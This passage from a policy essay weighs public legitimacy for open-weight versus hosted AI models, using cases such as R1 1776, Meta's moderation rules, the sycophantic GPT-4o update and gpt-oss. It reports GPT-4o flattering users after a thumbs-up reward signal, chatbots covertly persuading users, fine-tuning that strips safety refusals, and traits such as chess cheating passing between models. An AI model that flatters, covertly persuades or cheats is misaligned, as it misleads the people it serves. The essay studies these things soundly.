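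Removing Chinese models would not remove every trace of Chinese censorship either. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* that two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, gave answers more favourable to Beijing when researchers asked in Chinese than in English.

### The freedom to change a model

R1 1776 supports a serious objection to the argument for stronger legitimacy. It goes like this:

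1. What makes a choice of values objectionable is that people have to live with it.
2. People who have a model's weights can change its values, or switch to a version that somebody else has changed.
3. People who use a hosted model can do neither. They have to accept the provider's values or give up the model.
4. So open release imposes values on people less than hosting does, and needs less public backing beforehand.

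Somebody who dislikes R1's account of Taiwan can download R1 1776, whereas the outvoted minority in Offe's argument has to win a later vote. People who prefer the original R1 can keep it. Users of a hosted model can move to another provider, but they lose whatever else they liked about the first one.

People who run their own models value this freedom. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments from r/LocalLLaMA, a large online forum for people who run open models at home or at work. Members wanted to set their own safety standards and complained of "paternalistic" filters in commercial models. Some also wanted protection from changes made by providers. One member said that unannounced updates to a hosted model had broken their work.

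The objection is right about people like these, but it is weaker for those who never choose a model. People can hardly escape a model's values if they do not know they are using it. Most people use AI models through products whose makers chose the model, and Colville and colleagues note that the licences of Chinese open models generally do not require a company to reveal which one it has used. In March 2026 the software company Cursor drew criticism for building a coding model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot.

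Revising a model also takes skill and money. Perplexity needed experts, tens of thousands of prompts and enough computing power to retrain one of the largest open models in the world. Many people find it difficult even to run a model. Members of r/LocalLLaMA complained about the steep learning curve. One calculated that a computer with Apple's M4 chip would have to run at full capacity for six years to recover its cost through savings on OpenAI's fees. Others found it far cheaper to run large batches of work on their own computers.

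But once Perplexity had published R1 1776, other people could use it without modifying the model themselves. This helps people only if someone wants to make the version they need. An American company had good commercial reasons to remove Chinese censorship in major languages, but a small religious community that objects to how a model describes its beliefs may wait a long time for anyone to change it. The people who switched to R1 1776 also exchanged DeepSeek's values for those of Perplexity, another unelected company.

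Revision can also make a model more restrictive. Colville and colleagues mention cases in India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates where people adapted Chinese models to censor human rights content or promote narrower definitions of rights. A defender of open weights can fairly say that the original developer is not responsible for this. But whoever deploys a model has the power to revise it, and its users may end up worse off than they would be with the original.

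The strongest reply is that a model can affect people who do not use it. Suppose an immigration office uses an open-weight model to summarise conditions in the countries that asylum seekers have fled. If the model answers questions about political opposition with remarks about non-interference, an applicant may lose a good claim. The office could switch models, but the applicant cannot make it switch and may never learn that a model was involved. Blackburn was in a similar position. She could have downloaded Gemma and corrected her own copy, but other copies could still have generated accusations against her.

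People in that position benefit from the freedom to modify a model only if the organisation using it has a duty to check it and listen to complaints. This is mainly a reason to regulate the organisation. It becomes a reason to consult the public before release when many organisations depend on the same unmodified model, as with the schools that use one to mark essays.

Publication can also take a decision away from the public. Some members of r/LocalLLaMA welcomed open release partly because they thought later laws against AI would be unenforceable once the weights were out. They may have exaggerated, since governments can still regulate companies that use a model. But if publication does prevent a question from being settled by law, giving each user more freedom does not make up for that loss to the people who wanted to settle it that way.

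### Safeguards that are hard to remove

People who can revise a model can also remove protections that almost everyone wants. Casper and colleagues report that people have retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards, and that modified image models have become the most common tools for creating synthetic child sexual abuse material. Albergotti likewise concludes from CTGT's result that if censorship is easy to remove, so are other guardrails.

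Researchers are therefore looking for safeguards that survive retraining. Filters outside the model do not help, because anyone with the weights can run the model without them. Safeguards inside the model last longer, but Casper and colleagues think that enough further training can undo any of them, so a developer can only hope to make undoing them slow and expensive.

One promising approach is to filter the training data so that the model never learns the dangerous material. This seems to work best when a developer removes text on a whole scientific or engineering field, such as biology that could help someone make a weapon. It does not produce lasting results for simpler dispositions, such as toxicity or a tendency to refuse harmful requests. Developers can therefore make gaps in a model's knowledge fairly durable at present, but not its opinions on issues such as immigration.

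Knowledge and values are not entirely separate, though. Qiu and colleagues found that R1's reasoning often contained sensitive facts that its final answers left out or reworded. Those facts were already in the model, so Perplexity could train it to discuss them. If DeepSeek had removed every mention of them from the training text, Perplexity would first have had to add them through further training.

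Chinese rules already call for filtering training data. Under the 2024 standard, developers should reject a source of training text if more than 5% of it is illegal or harmful, and exclude anything that Chinese law censors. Ito and Takaguchi note that this rules out Wikipedia. R1's reasoning suggests that DeepSeek's filtering left in a good deal of censored material. More thorough filtering would make a model's censorship much harder to reverse. Safety researchers recommend the same technique for keeping information about biological weapons out of models.

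If users can easily change a value, they have a remedy when the developer chooses badly, and the developer can reasonably claim to need less public backing. Making the value hard to change removes that remedy and binds later users to the developer's original choice. The case for stronger legitimacy therefore applies most to the parts of a model that its developer has tried to make permanent.

A sensible policy would reserve durable safeguards for matters of very wide agreement and leave contested values easy to revise. Naseh and colleagues draw a distinction that might help. They call a refusal "global" if models from many companies share it, such as refusing to explain how to make explosives, and "local" if it reflects one developer's policies or beliefs. But the models they used to screen prompts came from OpenAI and Meta, and agreement between two American companies does not show that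 the rest of the world agrees.

Even a widely supported safeguard burdens people who would have wanted an exception. Casper and colleagues describe one filtering method that used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but threw out many harmless documents along with the dangerous ones. A medical school that wanted to use such a model to teach virology would have to restore the missing knowledge, and the better the safeguard worked, the harder that would be.

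## GPT-4o and Meta's moderation rules: what remains after a decision is reversed

The case for stronger legitimacy contrasts published weights with decisions that their makers can reverse. One objection is that those decisions can't be fully reversed either, because by the time a company rewrites a rule or withdraws a hosted model, people have already read the posts and acted on the answers. Meta and OpenAI each made a decision in 2025 that was about as easy to reverse as such decisions get, so they are a good test of how much remains after a reversal.

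### Meta's new rules on hateful posts

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end professional fact-checking and loosen its moderation over the coming months. The same day, it quietly rewrote its hate speech policy, and that change took effect immediately, according to CNN's *Calling women ‘household objects’ now permitted on Facebook* (2025).

Meta's new rules let users call women household objects and refer to transgender people as "it", both previously banned. Users could also call gay or transgender people mentally ill, because Meta said such claims are part of political and religious debate (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Meta dropped a ban on saying that a protected group does not or should not exist (CNN, 2025) and began to allow arguments for keeping one sex out of teaching, the police or the army. Slurs and Holocaust denial remained banned. Schneider (2025) compared the old and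 new texts in *Meta removes many hate speech protections* and found that Meta had also deleted every mention of the offline violence that hate speech can lead to.

The Oversight Board can overrule Meta on individual posts but can only advise it on rules. In April 2025 it decided 11 cases, the first in which it commented on the new policy. In *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* the Board complained that Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and had not told the public whether it had checked their effect on human rights. One of the Board's 17 recommendations was that Meta assess how the new rules affect immigrants and LGBTQ people, among others, and update the Board every six months.

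The Board also wanted Meta to remove the word "transgenderism" from the policy. PinkNews' *Anti-trans posts can stay, Meta board rules* (2025) quotes its reason: "For rules to be legitimate, Meta must frame them neutrally." Neutral wording may well be necessary, but the public still has no say in a neutrally worded rule that a company imposes overnight. The Board is an imperfect substitute for giving the public a say because Meta pays for it, as BusinessWorld's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* points out. Critics in Tech Policy Press thought the Board had been too quick to welcome Meta's January announcement.

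Only Meta could restore the old rules, and it could do so as quickly as it had dropped them. That ease of change also let Meta remove protections from millions of people without asking any of them. Donald Trump, then president-elect, said that his past threats against Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, were "probably" behind the changes. Whether or not that is true, when a company can change a rule in a day, a government can press it to do so.

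Three of the Board's cases show the limits of reversing a decision. During a week of riots in Britain in the summer of 2024, three Facebook posts called for violence against Muslims and immigrants, and Meta left them up. Meta did not classify the country as a high-risk location until 6 August, after all three posts had appeared, which the Board called too late. The following April, the Board ordered Meta to remove them. It found that the posts were likely to incite further violence, but it did not find that they had led to a particular attack. Removing them eight months later could not undo any attack they had already caused.

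### The flattering GPT-4o update

On Thursday, 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to roll out an update to GPT-4o, the hosted model then behind ChatGPT, and it finished on Friday. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

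OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made GPT-4o more sycophantic. OpenAI scores answers in preference training with several reward signals, and for this update it added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thinks the new signal weakened the main one, which had limited flattery. Changes to the model's memory and the freshness of its data may also have contributed. Each of these changes, including the new signal, had looked like an improvement when considered separately.

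OpenAI had no test for flattery. Its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and user data, and launched the update.

Thumbs-up ratings are a kind of public input, and probably the largest ever collected for a model's behaviour. They went wrong because they record whether people like an answer, not what sort of adviser they want. A person can enjoy praise for a bad business plan and still want an assistant that would have objected. Anyone who expects public input to improve a model's values has to explain how the process would find out what sort of adviser people want. In its first statement on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it was exploring "broader, democratic feedback" on how ChatGPT behaves by default.

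By Collingridge's standards, GPT-4o was easy to correct. OpenAI found the mistake within days and fixed it in about two more days. But it could do this only because it had kept the old version and because hardly anyone defended the new one, and OpenAI didn't either. If the update had shifted the model's answers on immigration, some users would have complained, others would have been pleased, and OpenAI might have decided the new answers were better.

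About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. Reversing the update on Tuesday would not have restored the job of anyone who quit that weekend because the model praised the idea. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode responded to a New York Times article about people whom a chatbot's answers had sent "spiraling". People had also reported chatbots feeding their delusions before the April update, and nobody has worked out how many people the update harmed.

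### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI removed the restored GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users protested, and OpenAI soon brought the model back for paying customers. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* says this took less than 24 hours, but Quiroz-Gutierrez's (2026) *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* says it took days. OpenAI (2026) explained that these customers had wanted more time to move their work to a new model and had liked GPT-4o's warmth. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 because, it said, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

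Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that this was about 100,000 people. Some of them had come to treat GPT-4o as a companion, and they disliked the newer models partly because OpenAI had trained them to discourage such attachments. A clinical psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some users might grieve as they would for a friend. For these users, the withdrawal was the irreversible event. They could have kept GPT-4o if it had been an open-weight model.

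OpenAI used its power to withdraw a model in April 2025 to protect people from a fault, and again in February 2026, when it took away something that a minority valued. Whether the February decision was good for them is contested. So a provider needs some right to withdraw a model as well as to launch it. In August 2025 OpenAI listened to subscribers who protested loudly, which is a poor way to learn what everyone else thought, including people who considered the model dangerous.

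OpenAI still offered GPT-4o to software developers after retiring it from ChatGPT, according to the company's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Some users also collected the model's answers to train imitations on their own computers.

### Whether a chatbot's influence lasts

If every deployment shapes people's values irreversibly, a chatbot's influence on its users should outlast the chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came close to testing this. Registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot the researchers had built. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups for another eight weeks.

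One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, one of those groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

| | Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | Shift in support for $1,500 a month |
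|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The 1-point figure has a margin of error from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect on that question could be zero. The effect on the broader measure in the middle column, which combines three questions, was barely statistically significant.

Covert persuasion had so little effect partly because people seldom talked about anything relevant. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added a news story and suggested topics to create more openings. Its mentions were also short, typically 54 words compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users still rated the chatbot as more biased than the unmodified one and were less willing to recommend it.

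Velez and colleagues did not measure how long either effect lasted. They had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it because the covert effect was so small.

In an earlier trial on the same platform, the researchers paid people to discuss social media and mental health with the chatbot. For nine days in July 2026, it either argued that social media is good for mental health or gave a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10, and nine weeks after the researchers removed the instructions it was 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

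In this trial, most of the effect wore off once the cause stopped. That counts against the claim that deployment shapes people irreversibly, at least on average and for one topic. A few people could still have changed permanently without it showing in the average. A temporary change in attitude can also have permanent results if an election happens before it fades, and Velez and colleagues think even the small covert effect they found could matter in a close election.

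Fading also depends on the persuasion stopping. A person's own copy of a slanted open-weight model will keep producing the same arguments whenever the subject comes up. So the trial gives some support to the idea that being able to switch a model off is valuable.

These results are weaker evidence about values that developers train into the weights. The covert persuasion came entirely from written instructions, and a company that trained a model to persuade might make it more effective. A built-in outlook also affects many subjects at once, over years. But it would usually lead a model to argue less forcefully than instructions to persuade would.

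### When models learn from their users

Small influences might build up instead of fading. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen. People tell a model what they think, and its developer trains the next version on what they said. That version repeats the popular opinions to everyone. Users take this as independent confirmation, although it partly reflects their own opinions. They become more confident, and the version after that learns from their confidence.

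In their mathematical model, one AI and *N* − 1 people try to estimate an unknown quantity, and all of them keep receiving new but imperfect evidence. Write *λ*₁ for how much weight the AI gives to each person's belief and *λ*₂ for how much weight each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means as much as to their own. What happens depends on whether

(*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂ > 1

The left side is roughly the factor by which borrowed confidence grows each time beliefs pass from the people to the AI and back. If it is 0.9, borrowed confidence fades and everyone approaches the truth. If it is 1.1, borrowed confidence is more than a hundred times as strong after 50 round trips, while the real evidence has only grown steadily, so the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 in both directions are enough to cause this.

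The proof shows that the group will not settle on exactly the right answer, but it does not show that the group will be far off. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that the condition does not automatically hold for millions of users, because people give each opinion less weight in a larger crowd.

The researchers also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small OpenAI model played people with opinions taken from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. One of the four topics was whether population decline would be good for future generations. In every round, another copy, acting as an authority, summed up what the group believed, and the simulated people revised their opinions after consulting it. On all four topics the group ended up near one extreme. This shows that the feedback loop can work in principle, but no human took part, the researchers told the simulated people how far to trust the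 authority, and no new evidence came from outside.

The researchers looked for evidence from real people in WildChat, which records a year of conversations by 167,062 users. They measured how varied the moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages were, and checked whether the trend turned downwards when a new version of GPT replaced an old one. On their main measure, it did at all three replacements they could study. Over the whole year, though, variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. When they followed individual heavy users, the results suggested a loss of variety but were not statistically significant on the main measure.

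Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they are not certain why the drops happened. Their measure is also an imperfect test of their hypothesis, because people may raise fewer subjects with a chatbot after learning what it is good for, without changing their minds about anything.

If the loop is real, it complicates the usual contrast between hosted and open-weight models. The loop depends on a developer repeatedly retraining its model on what people say. A provider can do this to a hosted model every few months, but a downloaded copy stays the same. The ability to revise hosted models, which is supposed to make them safer, would then also drive the lock-in. Open-weight developers could also contribute to the loop, since they train new models on recent text, but they cannot make everyone using an old version switch to the new one.

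### Traits that pass to other models

A hosted model's values can also remain in other models after its provider withdraws the original. The simplest way is for another developer to train on its answers, as happened with GPT-3.5's noncommittal replies in WildChat.

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found a much stranger way, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

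1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats.
2. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and throw away any answer that contains something other than numbers.
3. They train a "student" model on those numbers. Teacher and student start out as the same model.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it now names cats much more often than before.

A developer who read every line of that training data would find nothing about cats. Less innocent traits can also pass to a student through data that doesn't mention them. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. A student trained on numbers the teacher generated answered in French to 23.5% of questions with a woman's name and to none with a man's name. In another experiment, the teacher had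 a strong tendency to cheat at a computer chess game. A student trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model before training.

Researchers disagree about how robust this effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they retrained all of a student model's weights instead of a small add-on, and that it usually weakened or vanished when the student's standing instructions changed after training. Tang, Anand and Paulo (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026) did produce it with full retraining, though in very small models.

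For hosted models, the main question is whether traits can pass between different models. When *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested this with two open-weight families, OLMo and Qwen, nothing passed in either direction. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a weak effect. After training on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats, a Llama model named cats in a few percent of its answers, while another Qwen model did so in 57 to 80%. Tang and colleagues also found that traits passed between differently built models, but much more weakly. When teacher and student were the same model, students that clearly picked up a preference typically gained about 35 percentage points in the open-weight Pythia family and about 10 in OLMo. When one came from each family, the typical gain was 2.5 points.

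Hidden transfer therefore works best between models with a common origin. Outsiders do not have GPT-4o's weights, so its traits are most likely to spread this way among OpenAI's own models. Anyone can build on a published model, so open weights probably do leave more traits in other models this way than a hosted model does. Hosting has less of an advantage when the training data is ordinary text. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through prose that researchers had filtered.

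### Why a reversal can come too late

People who worry about badly chosen values are concerned about how those values affect voters, asylum seekers, children and later models, not about copies of weights as such. Those effects start on the first day, whoever holds the weights, and a company's ability to reverse its decision a week later does not help the people it has already harmed.

The worst example comes from social media rather than language models. In 2017 Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, out of the country, after years in which people had spread hatred of them on Facebook. The company admitted the following year that it had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence. Facebook could have quickly rewritten its moderation rules or hired more people who read Burmese, but doing either afterwards could not bring back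 the people who had been killed. Nobody has traced harm on that scale to the values in an open-weight model.

Lasting harm can also build up gradually. In its decision on two anti-migrant posts, a majority of the Oversight Board held that Meta may consider the cumulative effect of hateful content on human rights. A minority would have removed the posts only if they were likely to cause imminent violence. If the majority is right, a bad rule does more permanent damage the longer it stays in force, even if no single post does much.

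This weakens the argument for stronger legitimacy. If irreversible effects create a need for more public backing, then Facebook's rules and ChatGPT's personality needed it at least as much as a published model does. If such effects don't create that need, publishers of open weights don't need more backing either. Either way, being unable to recall the copies seems to make no difference.

### Stopping the cause

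The usual reply is that irreversibility comes in degrees. As Sunstein pointed out, every loss is irreversible in some sense, so we learn very little from the mere fact that a decision has permanent effects. We also need to know how many there are and whether anyone can prevent more. OpenAI could not undo what GPT-4o had already told people, but it could prevent another year of the same responses.

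Rough arithmetic shows how much that is worth. A user-week is one person using a faulty model for one week. The April update reached at most 500 million weekly users for about four days, or about 290 million user-weeks. If nobody ever corrects a fault in an open-weight model, but people gradually move to newer models so that its use halves every year, the total in user-weeks is about 75 times its initial number of weekly users.

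| Model with the fault | Weekly users at the start | How long the fault lasts | User-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, withdrawn quickly | 500 million | 4 days | 290 million |
| Hosted, not withdrawn for a year | 500 million | 1 year | 26 billion |
| Open-weight, widely used | 100 million | Until people stop using it | 7.5 billion |
| Open-weight, little used | 1 million | Until people stop using it | 75 million |

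Withdrawing the update after four days instead of a year reduced people's exposure to it by a factor of about 90. No publisher of open weights can get this large benefit, so the reply is right when it compares two models with the same number of users and the same fault.

It doesn't succeed for models in general. The little-used open model accumulates about a quarter as many user-weeks in its whole life as the hosted one did in four days. To match the hosted model, it would need to start with nearly 4 million weekly users. These estimates are crude because they treat all user-weeks alike, leave out people whom a model affects without their using it, and depend on how fast real use declines, which nobody knows. But changing the assumptions would only move the point at which the two models are equal.

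### Scale and duration

So the reply supports only a weaker claim than the one it was meant to defend. Being impossible to recall is one reason among several to ask for more public backing, along with how many people a model reaches, how serious a mistake would be, and how long its effects last. A hosted model with a billion users could easily need more legitimacy than an open-weight model that a few thousand hobbyists run. If covert persuasion shifted opinion by 1 percentage point, it would change the minds of 10 million people out of a billion, even if most of them drifted back after it stopped.

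Hosted models and models with published weights still differ in when they need public backing. A hosted model's provider knows roughly how many users it has and can limit the number. A regulator could therefore let a new model start with little public backing, then require a review at 10 million users and a more demanding one at 100 million. Publishing the weights rules out later reviews, as the comparison with Cigéo showed, and the developer doesn't know whether a thousand people or a hundred million will use the model. The developer therefore needs enough public backing for the widest plausible use before release.

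The case for holding hosted models to a lower standard of legitimacy also depends on the provider actually using its power to stop them. OpenAI withdrew the April update because it agreed that flattery was a fault. Meta thinks its 2025 rules are an improvement, so its ability to reverse them does little to reassure people who disagree. When a value is contested, the second row of the table may be a better guide than the first, since a provider that likes the value has no reason to withdraw the model after four days or after a year. This is another reason to treat hosted models more leniently only where outsiders can require changes.

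The number of users is not always the right measure of scale. Suppose a university publishes a model for a language with 50,000 speakers. It will always have far fewer users than ChatGPT, but it may be the only model that most of those speakers can use in their own language. They have as strong a claim to a say in its values as ChatGPT's users have to a say in ChatGPT's.

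## gpt-oss: a developer delays because the weights cannot be pulled back

In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the company's first open-weight language models since GPT-2 about a week before their planned release. He said the company needed time for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas", because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". Aidan Clark, who leads research at OpenAI, added, "This one can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). OpenAI can deprecate, or retire, a model it hosts, as it later did with GPT-4o.

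OpenAI had also delayed the release in June, but Altman gave a different reason then. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes him as saying the researchers had done something "unexpected and quite amazing" and needed more time. Only the July delay was a precaution. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned.

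Altman's reason for the delay is premise 2 of the argument for stronger legitimacy, that a choice nobody can correct later needs more justification beforehand. OpenAI used the delay to take precautions but did not involve the public.

### What OpenAI tested

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers had usually tested open-weight models by checking whether the version they were releasing refused dangerous requests, even though anyone who downloads a model can train the refusals away. So OpenAI's researchers did this to gpt-oss-120b themselves, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. Its general abilities did not suffer. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking. They assumed an attacker who had expert staff and at least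 a million dollars' worth of computing, but could not build such a model from scratch.

Neither version reached the level OpenAI calls "High" in its safety rules, which in biology means giving novices real help in creating known threats. The biology version did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model below that level, on all but one of the company's tests. No model OpenAI tested could complete any of the simulated attacks on a computer network without help.

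The biology version was generally a little better than other open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the dangerous knowledge already available. Even that may be an overestimate, since they had not retrained the other models in the same way. They gave this comparison more weight than in earlier releases because OpenAI could do so little after releasing the weights. Irreversibility therefore made OpenAI test harder, but it also made OpenAI focus more on what others had already published, which made the release easier to justify.

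OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the outside experts who reviewed the method as METR and SecureBio, two organisations that evaluate AI risks, and the researcher Daniel Kang. They read a draft, saw unpublished details and had an hour to question OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 they had marked as most urgent. Its internal Safety Advisory Group then judged the results.

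OpenAI has not said exactly which tests it ran during the extra weeks. But waiting for the results had option value, because a bad result could have stopped the release.

### What the review left out

The outside experts advised on how to estimate gpt-oss's dangerous abilities. Nobody asked them how the model should talk about abortion or immigration, and they had no special right to decide that.

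Most of the other tests in the model card measure whether gpt-oss follows OpenAI's policies, resists attempts to trick it, and gets facts right. In the tests of forbidden content, another AI model graded each answer against OpenAI's policy. Both gpt-oss models gave acceptable answers to 99.6% of the standard prompts about hate. That shows the training worked, but it can't show that the policy forbids the right content.

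The closest thing to a test of contested values was BBQ, a public set of questions that tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes. When a question didn't contain enough information to answer, gpt-oss-120b recognised this 87% of the time. The card reports no tests of political answers or flattery, even though OpenAI had withdrawn a flattering GPT-4o update three months earlier. OpenAI may have run such tests without publishing them.

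After the release, OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes to outsiders who found new safety problems in the models. Their findings could improve later models, but not the copies people had already downloaded. As far as the published record shows, OpenAI used the delay to learn about biology and hacking risks, not to find out whether it had chosen the right values.

### How OpenAI chose the values

According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the company aimed in the later stages of training to align gpt-oss with its Model Spec, a public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI trained gpt-oss with techniques similar to those it used for its hosted models, so the model's personality resembles ChatGPT's.

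Users can override the Model Spec's defaults but not its hard rules, most of which forbid the model from helping with serious harm. The February 2025 version encouraged thoughtful answers to politically sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda".

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that anyone at the company can propose a change to the Spec and that staff from several departments approve the final text. Outsiders can send comments or criticise the Spec in public, and OpenAI says it has made many changes as a result.

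The public had a small part in shaping the values before gpt-oss came out. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) mentions pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules and examples of the models' behaviour. Their views led to "some modifications", but they could not block anything, and OpenAI acknowledged that the studies were "not reflecting broad perspectives yet". The model card adds only that OpenAI developed gpt-oss with feedback from "the open-source community", without describing what that feedback was about.

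This procedure suits a hosted model better than an open-weight one. OpenAI expects to keep revising the Model Spec, and usually tries to describe how its models should behave now or within the next three months. It can retrain ChatGPT's models as the document changes. With gpt-oss, it fixed one version of its views on how a model should behave in copies that people may run for years. Altman's reason for delaying the release also applied to the model's values, but OpenAI chose them through its usual process.

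### "Based on democratic values"

Goldman (2025) reports in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* that Altman was excited at the launch for the world to build on American open models "based on democratic values". The phrase could mean values that democracies tend to hold, such as open debate, or values that people chose democratically.

Altman has a good case on the first reading. Under the Model Spec, no idea is inherently off limits for discussion, and OpenAI did not have to meet a standard like China's for refusing forbidden questions. He probably had the contrast with China in mind. Goldman describes the release as partly a response to Chinese open models, whose success had led Altman to admit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history".

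On the second reading, the phrase is wrong because OpenAI's employees made the decisions. A company can sincerely favour free debate without having the right to decide for everyone how a model should handle debate.

### Public input three weeks later

On 27 August, 22 days after the release, OpenAI published the results of a study in which about 1,000 people ranked possible answers to sensitive questions. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that participants agreed with the Model Spec, as another OpenAI model interpreted it, about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI reviewed the resulting proposals, adopted some, and promised to include them in the next version of the Model Spec.

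Those changes could not affect the gpt-oss weights people had already downloaded. A new Model Spec changes a model's built-in values only if OpenAI trains the model on it, and OpenAI can't make people replace their copies with retrained ones. OpenAI has put the February version of the Model Spec in the public domain, and anyone running gpt-oss who knew about a revised rule and agreed with it could add it to the model's standing instructions.

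Perhaps gpt-oss lost little by coming out first, since people mostly agreed with the existing rules and OpenAI thought larger changes needed more deliberation. Retraining would also have taken longer than 22 days. Still, political content was one of the areas where the participants and the company differed most. OpenAI had just held back a model for several weeks to learn about one kind of risk, and it could have done so again over this disagreement.

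### GPT-2 and staged release

OpenAI had been more cautious with GPT-2 in 2019. It feared that people would use the model to produce fake news and spam in bulk, so it released the model in stages. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes how the company published four versions over nine months, from smallest to largest, while it and outside partners studied the effects. The smaller versions wrote less convincingly, and OpenAI could look for misuse of each one before deciding whether to release the next.

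In August 2019, while the largest version was still unpublished, two Brown University researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own replication of it, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Others could therefore do the same, including the people OpenAI was worried about. OpenAI published the full model in November.

The replication weakened the case for staged release as a defence against misuse, because anyone who wanted a convincing text generator could now get one elsewhere. The replication would have mattered less if the worry had been about contested values. Another team's model can match the abilities of OpenAI's model and still answer questions about immigration quite differently, so OpenAI would still have reason to check its own model's answers after the other model was released.

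Developers who hold back a model's abilities today have less time before other models catch up than OpenAI had in 2019. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months on average, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Gpt-oss had hardly any lead, since other open models already came close to it on most of the biology tests.

Releasing the smallest version first is also a limited way to learn about values, because that version may not behave like the larger ones. The model card reports that on OpenAI's harder tests, gpt-oss-120b gave acceptable answers to about 90% of prompts involving threatening hate, and gpt-oss-20b to about 83%.

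A developer can instead host the model before releasing its weights. Stability AI tried this in 2022 with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images, but the weights leaked after 12 days. Solaiman thinks serious research into a model's effects on society takes at least several weeks and sometimes years. A developer that wants to learn from a hosted stage therefore has to wait that long and keep the weights secure in the meantime.

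OpenAI published both gpt-oss models at once. Before the launch, it worked with a few partners, including AI Sweden and the telecoms company Orange, on practical uses. A public trial on OpenAI's own computers would have shown how people in many countries reacted to the models' answers while the company could still change the models.

### A policy outside the weights

A developer that cannot correct a model's values after release could build in fewer of them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-safeguard, a classifier it trained from gpt-oss and released in October 2025. OpenAI recommends it for judging content "against a provided policy", not as a chatbot. A website's operator sends the model a policy and a post. The model reasons about whether the post breaks the policy and gives a verdict, and the operator can read the reasoning to check the verdict. With different policies, a forum for recovering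 gamblers could ban betting tips while a sports forum allowed them.

But an operator can also change the policy overnight without asking anyone, as Meta did with its moderation rules in January 2025.

Some of the judgement stays in the weights, because the model has to interpret the policy. When OpenAI used a model to apply the Model Spec in its August exercise, it warned that the results depended on which model did the interpreting, and that earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced that model's reading. For example, an instruction to fulfil requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum" has many possible interpretations. Two forums could adopt the same ban on "degrading" posts and get different decisions because they used different models.

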